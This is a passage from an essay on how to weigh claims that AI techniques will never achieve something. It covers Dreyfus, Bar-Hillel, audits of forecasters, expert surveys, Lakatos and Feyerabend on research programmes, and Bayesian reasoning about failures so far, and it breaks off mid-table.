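Dreyfus's main argument, developed in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), was about relevance. A program that bets on horses might have rules about each horse's age, past results and jockey. But the deciding fact in a race may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A person who hears about the quarrel sees at once that it could matter. The program needs a rule for it, and there is no end to the facts that could matter in some race. Programmers could add rules for deciding which rules apply, but those would need further rules. Dreyfus concluded that common sense comes from having a body, needs and practical skills, not from a store of facts. Because of these, he thought, some things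 in a situation already matter to a person before any reasoning begins.

Seymour Papert, who co-wrote *Perceptrons*, accused Dreyfus in 1968 of misunderstanding computers. Dreyfus's critics could also point to chess. He had written that no program could play even amateur chess, but in 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus protested that he had only been describing the programs of the time. A computer did beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, but chess has fixed rules and a small board, so the win hardly tested the argument about relevance.

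Cyc was a much better test. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, as statements in formal logic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom in expert systems, which were programs built from specialists' rules. Lenat's team spent decades entering millions of statements. Cyc found some commercial uses but never acquired the general common sense Lenat wanted.

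Dreyfus's verdict on rule-based AI and common sense has held for sixty years, but symbolic AI has done very well at other tasks. AAAI, the professional society for AI researchers, lists checking computer hardware, securing communications protocols and designing proteins among the uses of symbolic AI (AAAI, 2025). Nobody has proved that a version of Cyc with a hundred times as many rules would fail, but few people now want to build one.

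The broader claim in the title of Dreyfus's book has held up less well. A current LLM told that a jockey has quarrelled with the horse's owner can explain why that might affect the race, although it has no body and nobody wrote it a rule about quarrels. Dreyfus had partly allowed for this. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart wrote that neural networks avoided some of the problems of symbolic AI, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and human bodies. LLMs have made that doubt look much too strong.

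### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who in 1951 became the first full-time researcher in machine translation, made a similar argument with a worse outcome. In 1960 he tried to show that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy called John who finds the toy box he has been looking for.

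Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out what "pen" means in a sentence about a toy box in a pen. The word can mean a writing instrument or a small enclosure where children play, and French has different words for the two, so a translator must choose. English readers choose correctly without noticing, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Grammar and a dictionary don't supply that knowledge.

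Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested putting the knowledge into the machine. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because there is no limit to the facts that people know and can infer from other facts. Dreyfus used the same example in 1965.

Bar-Hillel was right about the translation programs of 1960, which combined dictionaries with rules of grammar, and right that translation requires knowledge of the world. In 1966 a US government committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and US funding collapsed. Bar-Hillel's advice to build machines that help human translators remained sensible for decades.

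But Bar-Hillel assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM began to translate using statistics from texts that people had already translated. Neural networks replaced this method in the 2010s, and the researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 first used it for translation. Current LLMs correctly translate the sentence about the pen, as well as new sentences that depend on the sizes of things. They learned these sizes from text, without anyone having to list them.

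Bar-Hillel's argument supported a narrower conclusion, that no program would translate well if people had to write out all the knowledge it used, and that would have been an excellent prediction. A little more of his original claim can still be defended if the standard is set high enough, because publishers and law firms still have people check machine translations of novels and contracts. But machines now translate ordinary letters to a standard he thought no machine could reach.

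### A few years away, every year

Researchers in speech recognition made the opposite mistake. Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on the technology, recalls in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that many of his colleagues in the 1990s thought natural spoken conversation with machines was close, and that they "kept saying 'a few years away' every year, for decades". In 2005 Matthew Paul Thomas collected Bill Gates's public predictions since 1997, in which Gates had variously said that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015.

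Gates's last date might count as correct by a loose standard, since by 2015 millions of people were giving spoken commands to their phones. Those phones could set a timer but couldn't hold a natural conversation. Pieraccini, who admits to some embarrassment because he was one of the people making the promises, says the expectations of the 1990s took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology to meet.

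In 1997, it would have been correct to predict that conversation with machines was more than ten years away. A prediction that it would never arrive would have seemed correct for a quarter of a century, as product after product disappointed, before turning out to be wrong. The methods of the 1990s were inadequate and the promises were premature, but neither fact showed what a later method would do.

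Speech was not unusual in this respect. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach human level. According to Sarma and colleagues, Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and earlier forecasts that had already failed.

### Grading the critics

Stories about famous predictions are a poor measure of accuracy, because someone chose which ones to tell. A few people have instead tried to grade whole collections of claims.

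The largest collection concerns Gary Marcus. davegoldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022. The models graded each claim against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. By this grading, Marcus was more right than wrong, and his claims about specific technical faults were the most accurate.

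The grading is weak, as davegoldblatt conceded in an online discussion copied by frontpage. Claude graded the claims from its own judgement and kept no record of its reasons or sources. ChatGPT's cross-check relied on AI companies' documents, which are unlikely to confirm harsh criticism of those companies. No person verified the grades. davegoldblatt called the method circular, because a language model was judging claims about language models, and had no good answer beyond publishing the data so that people could look for mistakes.

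The choice of claims in the collection matters even more. One reader noticed that it credits Marcus with the claim "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Other claims are about Tesla's marketing or the inability of current driver-assistance systems to cope with difficult roads. None of these is a forecast about the limits of a technique, though they may be true and worth saying. Many claims in the collection also nearly repeat one another. The models marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucination as supported, and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. Someone who writes many times that LLMs make things up shouldn't get credit for a separate prediction each time.

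davegoldblatt agreed that the overall accuracy was a distraction. The evidence went most strongly against Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and Marcus made more of them as it did. Yet Marcus thinks those claims did well. In early 2025, Marcus, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, argued that recent events had vindicated the 2022 essay with that title, because one of its key claims was about "pure scaling", meaning adding more data and computing power. Under that reading, the disappointment with GPT-4.5 and the shift to reasoning training count in its favour. Under the plain reading of the title, every model that has improved since 2022 counts against it, because those models are deep learning too. A grader has to choose a reading before giving a grade.

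In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of Ed Zitron, a technology writer who has often said that AI progress is over. Luu had ChatGPT list the predictions, then read or skimmed the posts behind them and corrected some of ChatGPT's interpretations. In 2024, Zitron argued that the hallucination problem would get no better and would hold AI at that year's level. He called Google's target of 500 million Gemini users so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. In November 2024, he described Meta as a dying company. Its revenue grew by 22% the following year, to $201 billion.

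Luu left out predictions that were almost bound to come true, such as Zitron's statement that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which shows why this is reasonable. If a forecaster gives probability $p_i$ to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over $n$ predictions is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

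Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a critic makes ten predictions at 99.9% confidence and all ten fail. The critic's score is 0.998, almost the worst possible. If the critic adds 990 trivial predictions at the same confidence and all of them come true, the score falls to about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the added predictions taught nobody anything.

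Zitron didn't attach probabilities to his predictions, so Luu had to infer extreme confidence from extreme language, which people who write angrily for a living may not mean literally. Luu also expects the audit to contain errors and admits that reading so much bad reasoning makes a checker careless. A more serious gap for judging claims about what AI will never do is that Luu scored only predictions that had already resolved. Luu left out Zitron's claim that progress towards general intelligence would never happen, because it could never be confirmed by a particular date.

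Zitron seems to have made a similar shift. Luu notes that Zitron made fewer dated predictions and more open-ended ones after writing that it wasn't very useful to attach times to predictions. A critic who does this will have fewer failures to count, whether or not their judgement has improved.

### Grading the forecasters

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, publishes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Each prediction specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline. State of AI Report (2026) reports 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

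Most of these forecasts were about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and predicting that nothing unusual would happen would often have scored better. A coin, which would get about half of all yes-or-no questions right, is therefore the wrong comparison. We can't judge whether 48% is impressive without knowing how likely each event seemed at the time. The forecasters also grade themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. The latest round had two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

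Their misses are more informative than their average score, because some of the predictions came true after the deadline. In 2018 they predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this wrong a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Their 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training one model also came true too late to count. In forecasts made up to 2024, they scored 63% on research, with half credit for partial hits, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. But only 16 forecasts were about research, and nine of those were full hits. With so few cases, the underlying rate of full hits could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters.

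Forecasts in a broader, less systematic sample did worse. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor, who collects AI predictions every year, graded twelve about 2025. Nine overestimated progress, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human and another that AI would soon replace half of all white-collar jobs. Taylor's own forecast underestimated how well LLMs would follow odd instructions about repeating words. One prediction was partly right, and the only fully correct one came from Marcus, who predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of the year.

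Marcus can therefore have the best result in one collection and a poor record on "hitting a wall" in another. The successful prediction covered a fixed list and a fixed date, so Marcus only needed to know that LLMs would not improve that much in the time available, not what their final limits were.

Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to have high expectations. Twelve predictions that one person happened to notice can't establish how often optimists are wrong. Some of the misses also look different a year later. Aidan McLaughlin, listed as Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2025. None did, but Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Even if the prediction deserved its failing grade, anyone who concluded from that grade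 that LLMs were far from such a proof would have been wrong.

Victor Taelin first underestimated AI and then overestimated it. After losing $10,000 on the claim that GPT models would never solve a certain puzzle, he offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Taylor marked this forecast false too.

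### What experts expect

A survey of many experts might be more reliable than individual forecasts. In AAAI's 2025 study, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Critics of LLMs quote this figure more often than any other. Fortune (2025) contrasted it with the forecasts of company leaders such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and noted that such forecasts help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending.

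AAAI surveyed 475 people. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about; 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. Even if only a third of them answered the questions on general intelligence, random sampling error would be about seven percentage points, far too small to overturn the majority. Who chose to answer and how they understood the question are bigger concerns.

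A researcher could think scaling was unlikely to be enough and still expect general intelligence within ten years from LLMs combined with other techniques. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. The study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as reasoning training arrived, so respondents may not have agreed on whether it was one of the "current approaches". AAAI never asked whether LLMs had a permanent limit, so the 76% can't be quoted as an answer to that question.

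Surveys about dates are even more sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same achievement, one in terms of tasks and the other in terms of occupations. Sarma and colleagues, in a text that language models largely drafted and people then checked, attribute the 69-year gap to automation needing economic deployment as well as ability. That can't be the whole explanation, since the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions.

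The first median in the same survey was 13 years earlier than in 2022, but the change is smaller over a longer period. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, cites a 2011 poll by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom with a median of 2050. The median had therefore moved by only three years in twelve, although the respondents were different people and the question was not quite the same.

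Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, attended by all the living participants of the founding meeting at Dartmouth College. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of respondents chose "never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years. Many experts were therefore willing to say "never", but about an ability so broad that no event since then could prove them wrong.

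More recent surveys cover measurable outcomes. In late 2025, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from 2%. People will be able to check that forecast in a few years, but it is about how widely AI will be used and is little help in judging what AI can eventually do.

Individual experts have revised their forecasts in both directions. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, moved his forecast for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The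 speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was less impressed. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from the same month, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. A year earlier, he had given around a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. The predicted outcomes differ, so it isn't clear that the mathematical results changed his forecast.

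Patel and Erdil both know about the proofs, but they disagree about how well success in mathematics predicts success in other work. The same question divides people when they compare tasks that have a clear answer with tasks that don't. A vote among such experts shows how many hold each view, and that number can change quickly after a few striking results.

### Which past cases count

These records could be combined into a base rate, the share of similar claims that turned out to be true, but it is hard to decide which claims are similar. If nine out of ten claims that AI would never do something had failed, that would seem a good reason to doubt the next one. Statisticians call the group of claims chosen for comparison a reference class, and LeCun's claim that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence could be placed in several.

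| Reference class | Examples | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Famous claims that no machine would do some task | Bar-Hillel on translation | Mostly wrong |
| Claims that LLMs would never do a specific task | Taelin's puzzle | Many wrong, some still open |
| Claims that a particular method would not lead to human-level AI | Dreyfus on symbolic AI | None clearly refuted |
| Predictions that human-level AI would arrive by a date now past | Simon's twenty years, Musk on 2025 | Wrong |

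The first two rows count against LeCun, while the other two seem to support him. Counting more cases can't settle which row his claim belongs in, because that depends on whether LLMs resemble earlier methods in the ways that matter, which the two sides dispute.

The third row is also less impressive than it looks. A claim in that row fails only if the method leads to human-level AI. Until some method does, every sceptic in the row has a perfect record, including any who gave bad reasons, and the row would look the same even on the day before the first success.

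Selective memory distorts the first row. Suppose people had made 1,000 claims that machines would never do various things, and 800 of them still held. If writers remembered half of the failed claims, because they make good stories, but only 5% of those that held, they would remember 100 failures and 40 claims that held. Someone who checked only the remembered claims would find that 71% had failed, when the true figure was 20%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones because nobody recorded all the claims at the time. The critics of *Perceptrons* and the blogger who won the image bet had good reasons to retell their stories, but few people retell doubts about forgotten programs that never worked.

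Claims without deadlines bias the record, however carefully they are collected. Events can refute a "never" but can't confirm it, so if a grader counts only settled claims, every "never" on the list will have failed, even if the critics were good. Open-ended optimistic claims benefit from the same rule, because they can be settled only by coming true. Luu's choice to leave out claims that can't resolve was sensible for an audit of one writer, but a base rate for "never" drawn from such audits would reflect the rule for inclusion, not how reliable such claims are.

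Predictions can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and pessimistic ones can drive them away. After the 1966 report on machine translation, far fewer American researchers worked on the problem. The lack of progress in the following years was therefore partly a result of the verdict and can't count as independent support for it. LLMs, by contrast, have received enormous investment, which gives them a better chance of succeeding than most earlier methods had.

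Past cases are more useful for checking a new argument than for estimating how likely it is to be right. Bar-Hillel saw that nobody could write down everything a translator knows, and wrongly concluded that no machine could know it. LeCun made a very similar mistake about the object on the table when he assumed that a model couldn't learn a fact unless some text stated it. Byrnes's argument about models with frozen parameters is more like Dreyfus's argument about rules. It concerns a limit that developers could escape only by changing their method, and it leaves open what they could build if they did.

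## Whether a young research programme can be judged at all

People have dismissed some AI methods too soon and excused others for too long, so it matters how much time a technique should get before it is judged. Philosophers of science argued about this in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly using examples from physics. Imre Lakatos held that no experiment can immediately justify rejecting a young line of research. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards could never justify rejecting one.

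### Hard core and protective belt

Karl Popper wanted scientists to say in advance which result would make them give up a theory, and to give it up if that result occurred. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, objected that good scientists don't work this way. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it could not properly explain the moon's motion. They kept the theory and continued to work on the problem.

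The discovery of Neptune, Popper's favourite success story, has the same problem. In the nineteenth century Uranus strayed from its predicted path. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier assumed that Newton was right, and each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Lakatos thought that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's theory and blamed the Earth's atmosphere or something hiding the planet.

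Lakatos judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, the assumptions its members refuse to give up. For Newton's followers these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a protective belt of other assumptions, such as how air bends light or how many planets there are. When a prediction fails, the members change these other assumptions.

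Since any programme can survive like this, survival is no sign of quality. Lakatos judged programmes by whether their changes led to new predictions. A programme is progressive if its repairs predict facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its repairs only explain known facts, or if its new predictions keep failing. Astronomers could have explained the path of Uranus by declaring that it moves irregularly, but by proposing another planet they also predicted where a telescope would find one.

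Lakatos distinguished three kinds of bad repair, which he called ad hoc. Some predict nothing beyond the failure they explain, and some make new predictions that nobody confirms. The third kind predicts correctly but has no connection to the ideas that guide the programme. He thought this lack of connection was why Max Planck was unhappy with his own radiation formula of 1900, which Planck considered arbitrary.

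An AI paradigm is a way of building things, so Lakatos's terms need some translation. The hard core of LLM research might be the claim that a large neural network acquires general abilities by learning to predict text and then training further. The protective belt would include model size, data, reasoning training and the surrounding software. Suppose a model fails at a type of puzzle, and its developer adds thousands of solved examples to the training data. If the model then solves that puzzle but improves at nothing else, the repair is ad hoc. If a training method introduced for mathematics also makes the model better at planning experiments, the programme is progressing.

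### Why young programmes need time

The kinetic theory of heat treats heat as the motion of atoms. Lakatos points out that it lagged for decades behind a rival theory that described heat without mentioning atoms, and overtook it only in 1905, by explaining Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Anyone who judged the two by their results in 1890 would have given up on the theory that turned out to be right. Lakatos concluded that scientists should treat "budding programmes leniently", because they may take decades to produce anything new. Even after a programme's early years, he didn't demand progress at every step. By that standard, one disappointing model such as GPT-4.5 is not a sign of degeneration.

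It is also hard to tell at the time which failures matter. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, but regarded this as one of many unsolved difficulties. The mismatch became a famous refutation only after Einstein's theory explained it. Researchers know many things that LLMs do badly, but they may not know which of these failures refute the approach until another method succeeds where LLMs fail.

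Early success is not conclusive either. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom made striking predictions and attracted many of the best physicists of the time. By the early 1920s, experimenters were finding new facts faster than the programme could predict them, and attempts to repair it were becoming desperate. In 1925 two physicists proposed that the electron spins, although in their version its surface would have to move faster than light. By then a rival programme, wave mechanics, had begun to replace Bohr's. It explained Bohr's successes, predicted new facts, and solved problems that his programme could not approach.

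For Lakatos, only a rival like this gives scientists an objective reason to abandon a programme. This standard is more useful for deciding what to work on than for judging what a technique will never do. If LeCun's world models overtook LLMs, researchers would have good reason to switch, but this wouldn't show what LLMs could have achieved with another ten years of work. Lakatos once believed that a programme has a natural saturation point, but he later dropped the idea because nobody can determine in advance the limits of people's ability to invent new theories.

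### Feyerabend's objection

In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Feyerabend pointed out that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. He argued that Lakatos's standards therefore have practical force only with a time limit, and are otherwise a "verbal ornament". But any limit would be arbitrary, because "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A limit of thirty years might have condemned the kinetic theory just before it succeeded.

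An example from Lakatos's own circle supports the objection. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that research explaining differences in IQ scores between groups by their environments was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), James Flynn showed that scores had risen enormously from one generation to the next. The people with higher scores were the children and grandchildren of those with lower ones, so heredity could not explain the rise, and the environmental programme moved ahead of the hereditarian one.

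Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do about it. He held that scientists may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit how badly it has done. He compared this to playing a risky game, which can be rational: "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk." He also held that the records of both programmes should be public at all times.

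The *Imre Lakatos* entry compares this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. It considers Feyerabend's objection an open problem for Lakatos's theory and finds no developed reply in the two men's surviving letters. Lakatos also weakened his own answer by writing, in the same note, that journals should refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating programme and that research foundations should refuse them money. This is advice, and it brings back the danger of stopping a programme that would later succeed, as kinetic theory did.

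Lakatos did not find a rule for when to abandon a research programme, and probably no general rule exists. But a judgement that forbids nothing can still be useful, and Feyerabend was too quick to call it empty. A credit rating doesn't forbid a bank to make a loan, but it makes it much harder for the bank to claim afterwards that nobody knew the risk. A statement that LLM research is progressing or degenerating can be useful in the same way, as long as it is dated and nobody treats it as a forecast of where the research will end.

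### Working on an idea without believing in it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means relying on it as the best available account of its subject, and pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. He thought scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but could reasonably pursue a different one. According to Von Eckardt's *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), Laudan's rule is that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is progressing faster than any of its rivals.

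Galileo's physics at first solved far fewer problems than Aristotle's, which was nearly two thousand years older. John Dalton's atomic theory of the early nineteenth century also had more promise than achievements. A scientist could work on either new theory without believing it was already the better one.

People can doubt what LLMs will eventually achieve and still build them. Most respondents to AAAI's survey expressed doubts about scaling, but those doubts gave them no reason to stop working on current approaches, which might still help to design drugs or write software. Large investments in LLMs are also weak evidence that investors expect human-level AI, since many could make money without it.

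Laudan's rule has its own difficulties. Von Eckardt criticised it using the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. A new field can also make fast progress by solving its easiest problems first, as Dreyfus thought symbolic AI had done. If everyone had joined whichever programme was progressing fastest, nobody would have worked on the kinetic theory during the decades when it progressed slowly. A field therefore does better if some people ignore the rule, even when following it would be sensible for each of them.

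### What nobody can know yet

Popper had a more general reason to distrust long-range forecasts. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that we can't predict the course of history because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, which we can't predict by scientific methods. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason for thinking this growth unpredictable: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." If someone in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

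Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that nobody can have future knowledge now, but only by definition, if the term means what people will know later and don't know now. That doesn't prove that there will be any such knowledge, or that nobody can foresee roughly what it will be. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it.

The television example shows the main limit of Popper's argument. One can know that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution, just as someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can be fairly sure that a locksmith will open it. Scott Alexander predicted that image generators would learn to put the key in the raven's mouth, and he didn't need to know how GPT-4o would work. Popper's argument is therefore compatible with educated guesses about what researchers will achieve. It is a stronger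 objection to certainty, because certainty requires a claim about ideas that nobody has had yet.

Confident promises and confident denials are both open to the objection that they depend on what people will invent later. Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level research within two years depended partly on methods that nobody had invented when he made it. LeCun's claim that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence depends on nobody ever inventing a method that gets them there. His claim is broader, because it rules out every future method, whereas Amodei needed only a few new ideas to work within two years.

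Popper accepted conditional predictions, which are claims about what will happen if certain conditions hold. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, which AI research is not. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law. The doubling of time horizons that METR found is a trend, and it will last only as long as its causes do. A conditional version, such as "if spending and research continue at this rate, horizons will probably keep doubling for another year", is much easier to defend.

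Popper's argument does not apply to mathematical proofs. Nobody can predict what computer scientists will know in a hundred years, but Turing's theorem will still hold. Such a proof limits what anyone can discover, so there is no need to predict what they will discover.

### Ways round that nobody has found

A sceptic without a proof often argues by elimination, saying that researchers have tried every way round an obstacle that anyone can think of and none has worked. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford explained why this argument can fail. He studied scientists who accepted a theory because it beat every alternative they knew. They had repeatedly failed to think of other theories that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted, which Stanford called the problem of unconceived alternatives. Darwin, for instance, thought that every part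 of a parent's body sends out tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs and build the same part in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because the same inherited material had shaped both.

Bar-Hillel made this kind of mistake when he overlooked programs that would learn to translate from text. Optimists can make it too when they say that LLMs must be the route to general intelligence because no other approach works as well. They are also arguing by elimination, and their list of approaches may not include the right one.

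Stanford's critics reply that science now has far more people looking for alternatives. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may make scientists more cautious about unusual ideas, so a larger community doesn't necessarily search more widely.

Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger came to a more hopeful conclusion in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). They were responding to a dispute about string theory, which physicists could not test directly but which many thought had no serious competitor. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, failing to find alternatives to a theory is some evidence for it. The more alternatives there are, the more likely someone is to have found one, so finding none suggests that there are few. The fewer there are, the more likely the theory is to be right.

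The same reasoning applies to obstacles. Let $N$ be the number of ways round an obstacle, and let $F$ be the fact that researchers have looked for one and found nothing. If there is no way round, they are certain to find nothing, so $P(F \mid N=0) = 1$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(N=0 \mid F) = \frac{P(N=0)}{P(F)}.$$

Failing to find a way round makes it more likely that none exists, unless failure was certain from the start ($P(F) = 1$). But if a way round would have been very hard to find, $P(F)$ is close to 1 and the failure barely raises that likelihood. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger acknowledge that scientists may fail to find an alternative simply because the problem is too hard for them.

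Sometimes a long search has justified giving up. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, or solutions to three ancient problems in geometry: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle with ruler and compasses. It had no proof that any of these was impossible, but people had been trying for centuries, using many different methods, and anyone who succeeded would have become famous. The academy was right about all four. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that the cube and angle problems were impossible, in the 1840s physicists established the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that the circle could not be squared.

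Recent mathematics shows the risk of relying too much on past failures to judge what is possible. Excellent mathematicians had failed for decades to solve many of the open problems that AI solved in 2026. The solutions existed but were too hard for those mathematicians to find, so their failures were poor evidence about whether the problems could be solved.

Failure to overcome an obstacle is most informative when many capable people have wanted to overcome it, have tried very different approaches, and have solved similarly hard problems elsewhere. By this test, hallucination is a better candidate for a lasting weakness of LLMs than the lack of continual learning. Every major developer has had strong reasons to stop its models making things up and has tried for years, but developers have had much less reason to pursue continual learning. However, they have mostly tried to fix hallucination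 in LLMs of broadly the same kind, so their failures are weaker evidence about designs that differ more.

### When "it is still early" stops being a defence

If critics should give young techniques time, supporters of a failing one can always ask for more. They can call any missed target premature and any failure a problem for the next version. Cyc's supporters could have said at any point in forty years that it only needed more rules. Years are also a poor measure of how young a technique is. Two years of work by thousands of researchers with huge budgets may test an idea far more thoroughly than ten years of work by three people.

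Lakatos's distinction suggests what to look for instead.

| | Signs of progress | Signs of degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Supporters meet them, or explain a delay in a way that others can check | A new date replaces the old one again and again, for no new reason |
| Repairs | A change also brings success on tasks that nobody was aiming at | Each change fixes only the failure that prompted it |
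| Predictions | Supporters forecast results before the test | Supporters explain results only after the test |
| Definition of success | Stays the same until the result is in | Changes once the result is known |

One of these signs on its own means little. Speech recognition researchers missed their deadlines for decades and still succeeded, although with a very different technology. But if researchers keep missing deadlines and their repairs lead to no new predictions, "it is still early" is no longer a reason to expect success, even though nobody has proved success impossible.

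In 2026 LLM research was clearly progressing by these standards. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the growth of time horizons, and later models matched or beat the forecast. Systems also solved mathematical problems with no known solutions for their developers to copy. There was much less evidence of progress on tasks that depend on judgement, such as choosing between research proposals. If developers keep promising improvement on these tasks, but each new model improves only on the particular tests it was trained for, that part of the programme will be degenerating even while the mathematics continues to advance.

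Scepticism about LLMs can degenerate in the same way. A sceptic makes a successful prediction by naming a task that LLMs then fail, as Marcus did with his list for 2025. If a model passes the test and the sceptic replies that it never tested real understanding, that reply is a repair. The repair is good if the sceptic can name another task that the model should fail for the same reason, and the model does fail it. Critics of the Winograd Schema Challenge did this when they showed that systems with high scores still relied on shallow cues. A sceptic who explains away every success without ever saying what should fail next is no easier to defend than a developer who always needs one more year.

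## How much a failure so far should lower the odds

A gardener whose seeds haven't sprouted after two days has learned almost nothing about whether they are alive, but after two months can reasonably throw them out. A technique's failure to do something so far is the same kind of evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much it should count.

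Let $C$ be the claim that the technique can do $X$, meaning that some version of it eventually will, and let $F$ be the fact that no version has done so yet. Let $s$ be the chance that a capable technique would have succeeded by now. An incapable technique is certain to have failed, so

$$P(C \mid F) = \frac{P(C)\,(1-s)}{P(C)\,(1-s) + 1 - P(C)}.$$

The prior, $P(C)$, is the probability before taking the failure into account. The rule is simpler in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A failure multiplies the odds by $1-s$. A prior of 50% gives odds of 1. If a capable technique would have had a 20% chance of succeeding by now, the odds fall to 0.8, or a probability of 44%. If it would have had a 90% chance, they fall to 0.1, or about 9%.

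| Chance that a capable technique would have succeeded by now | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
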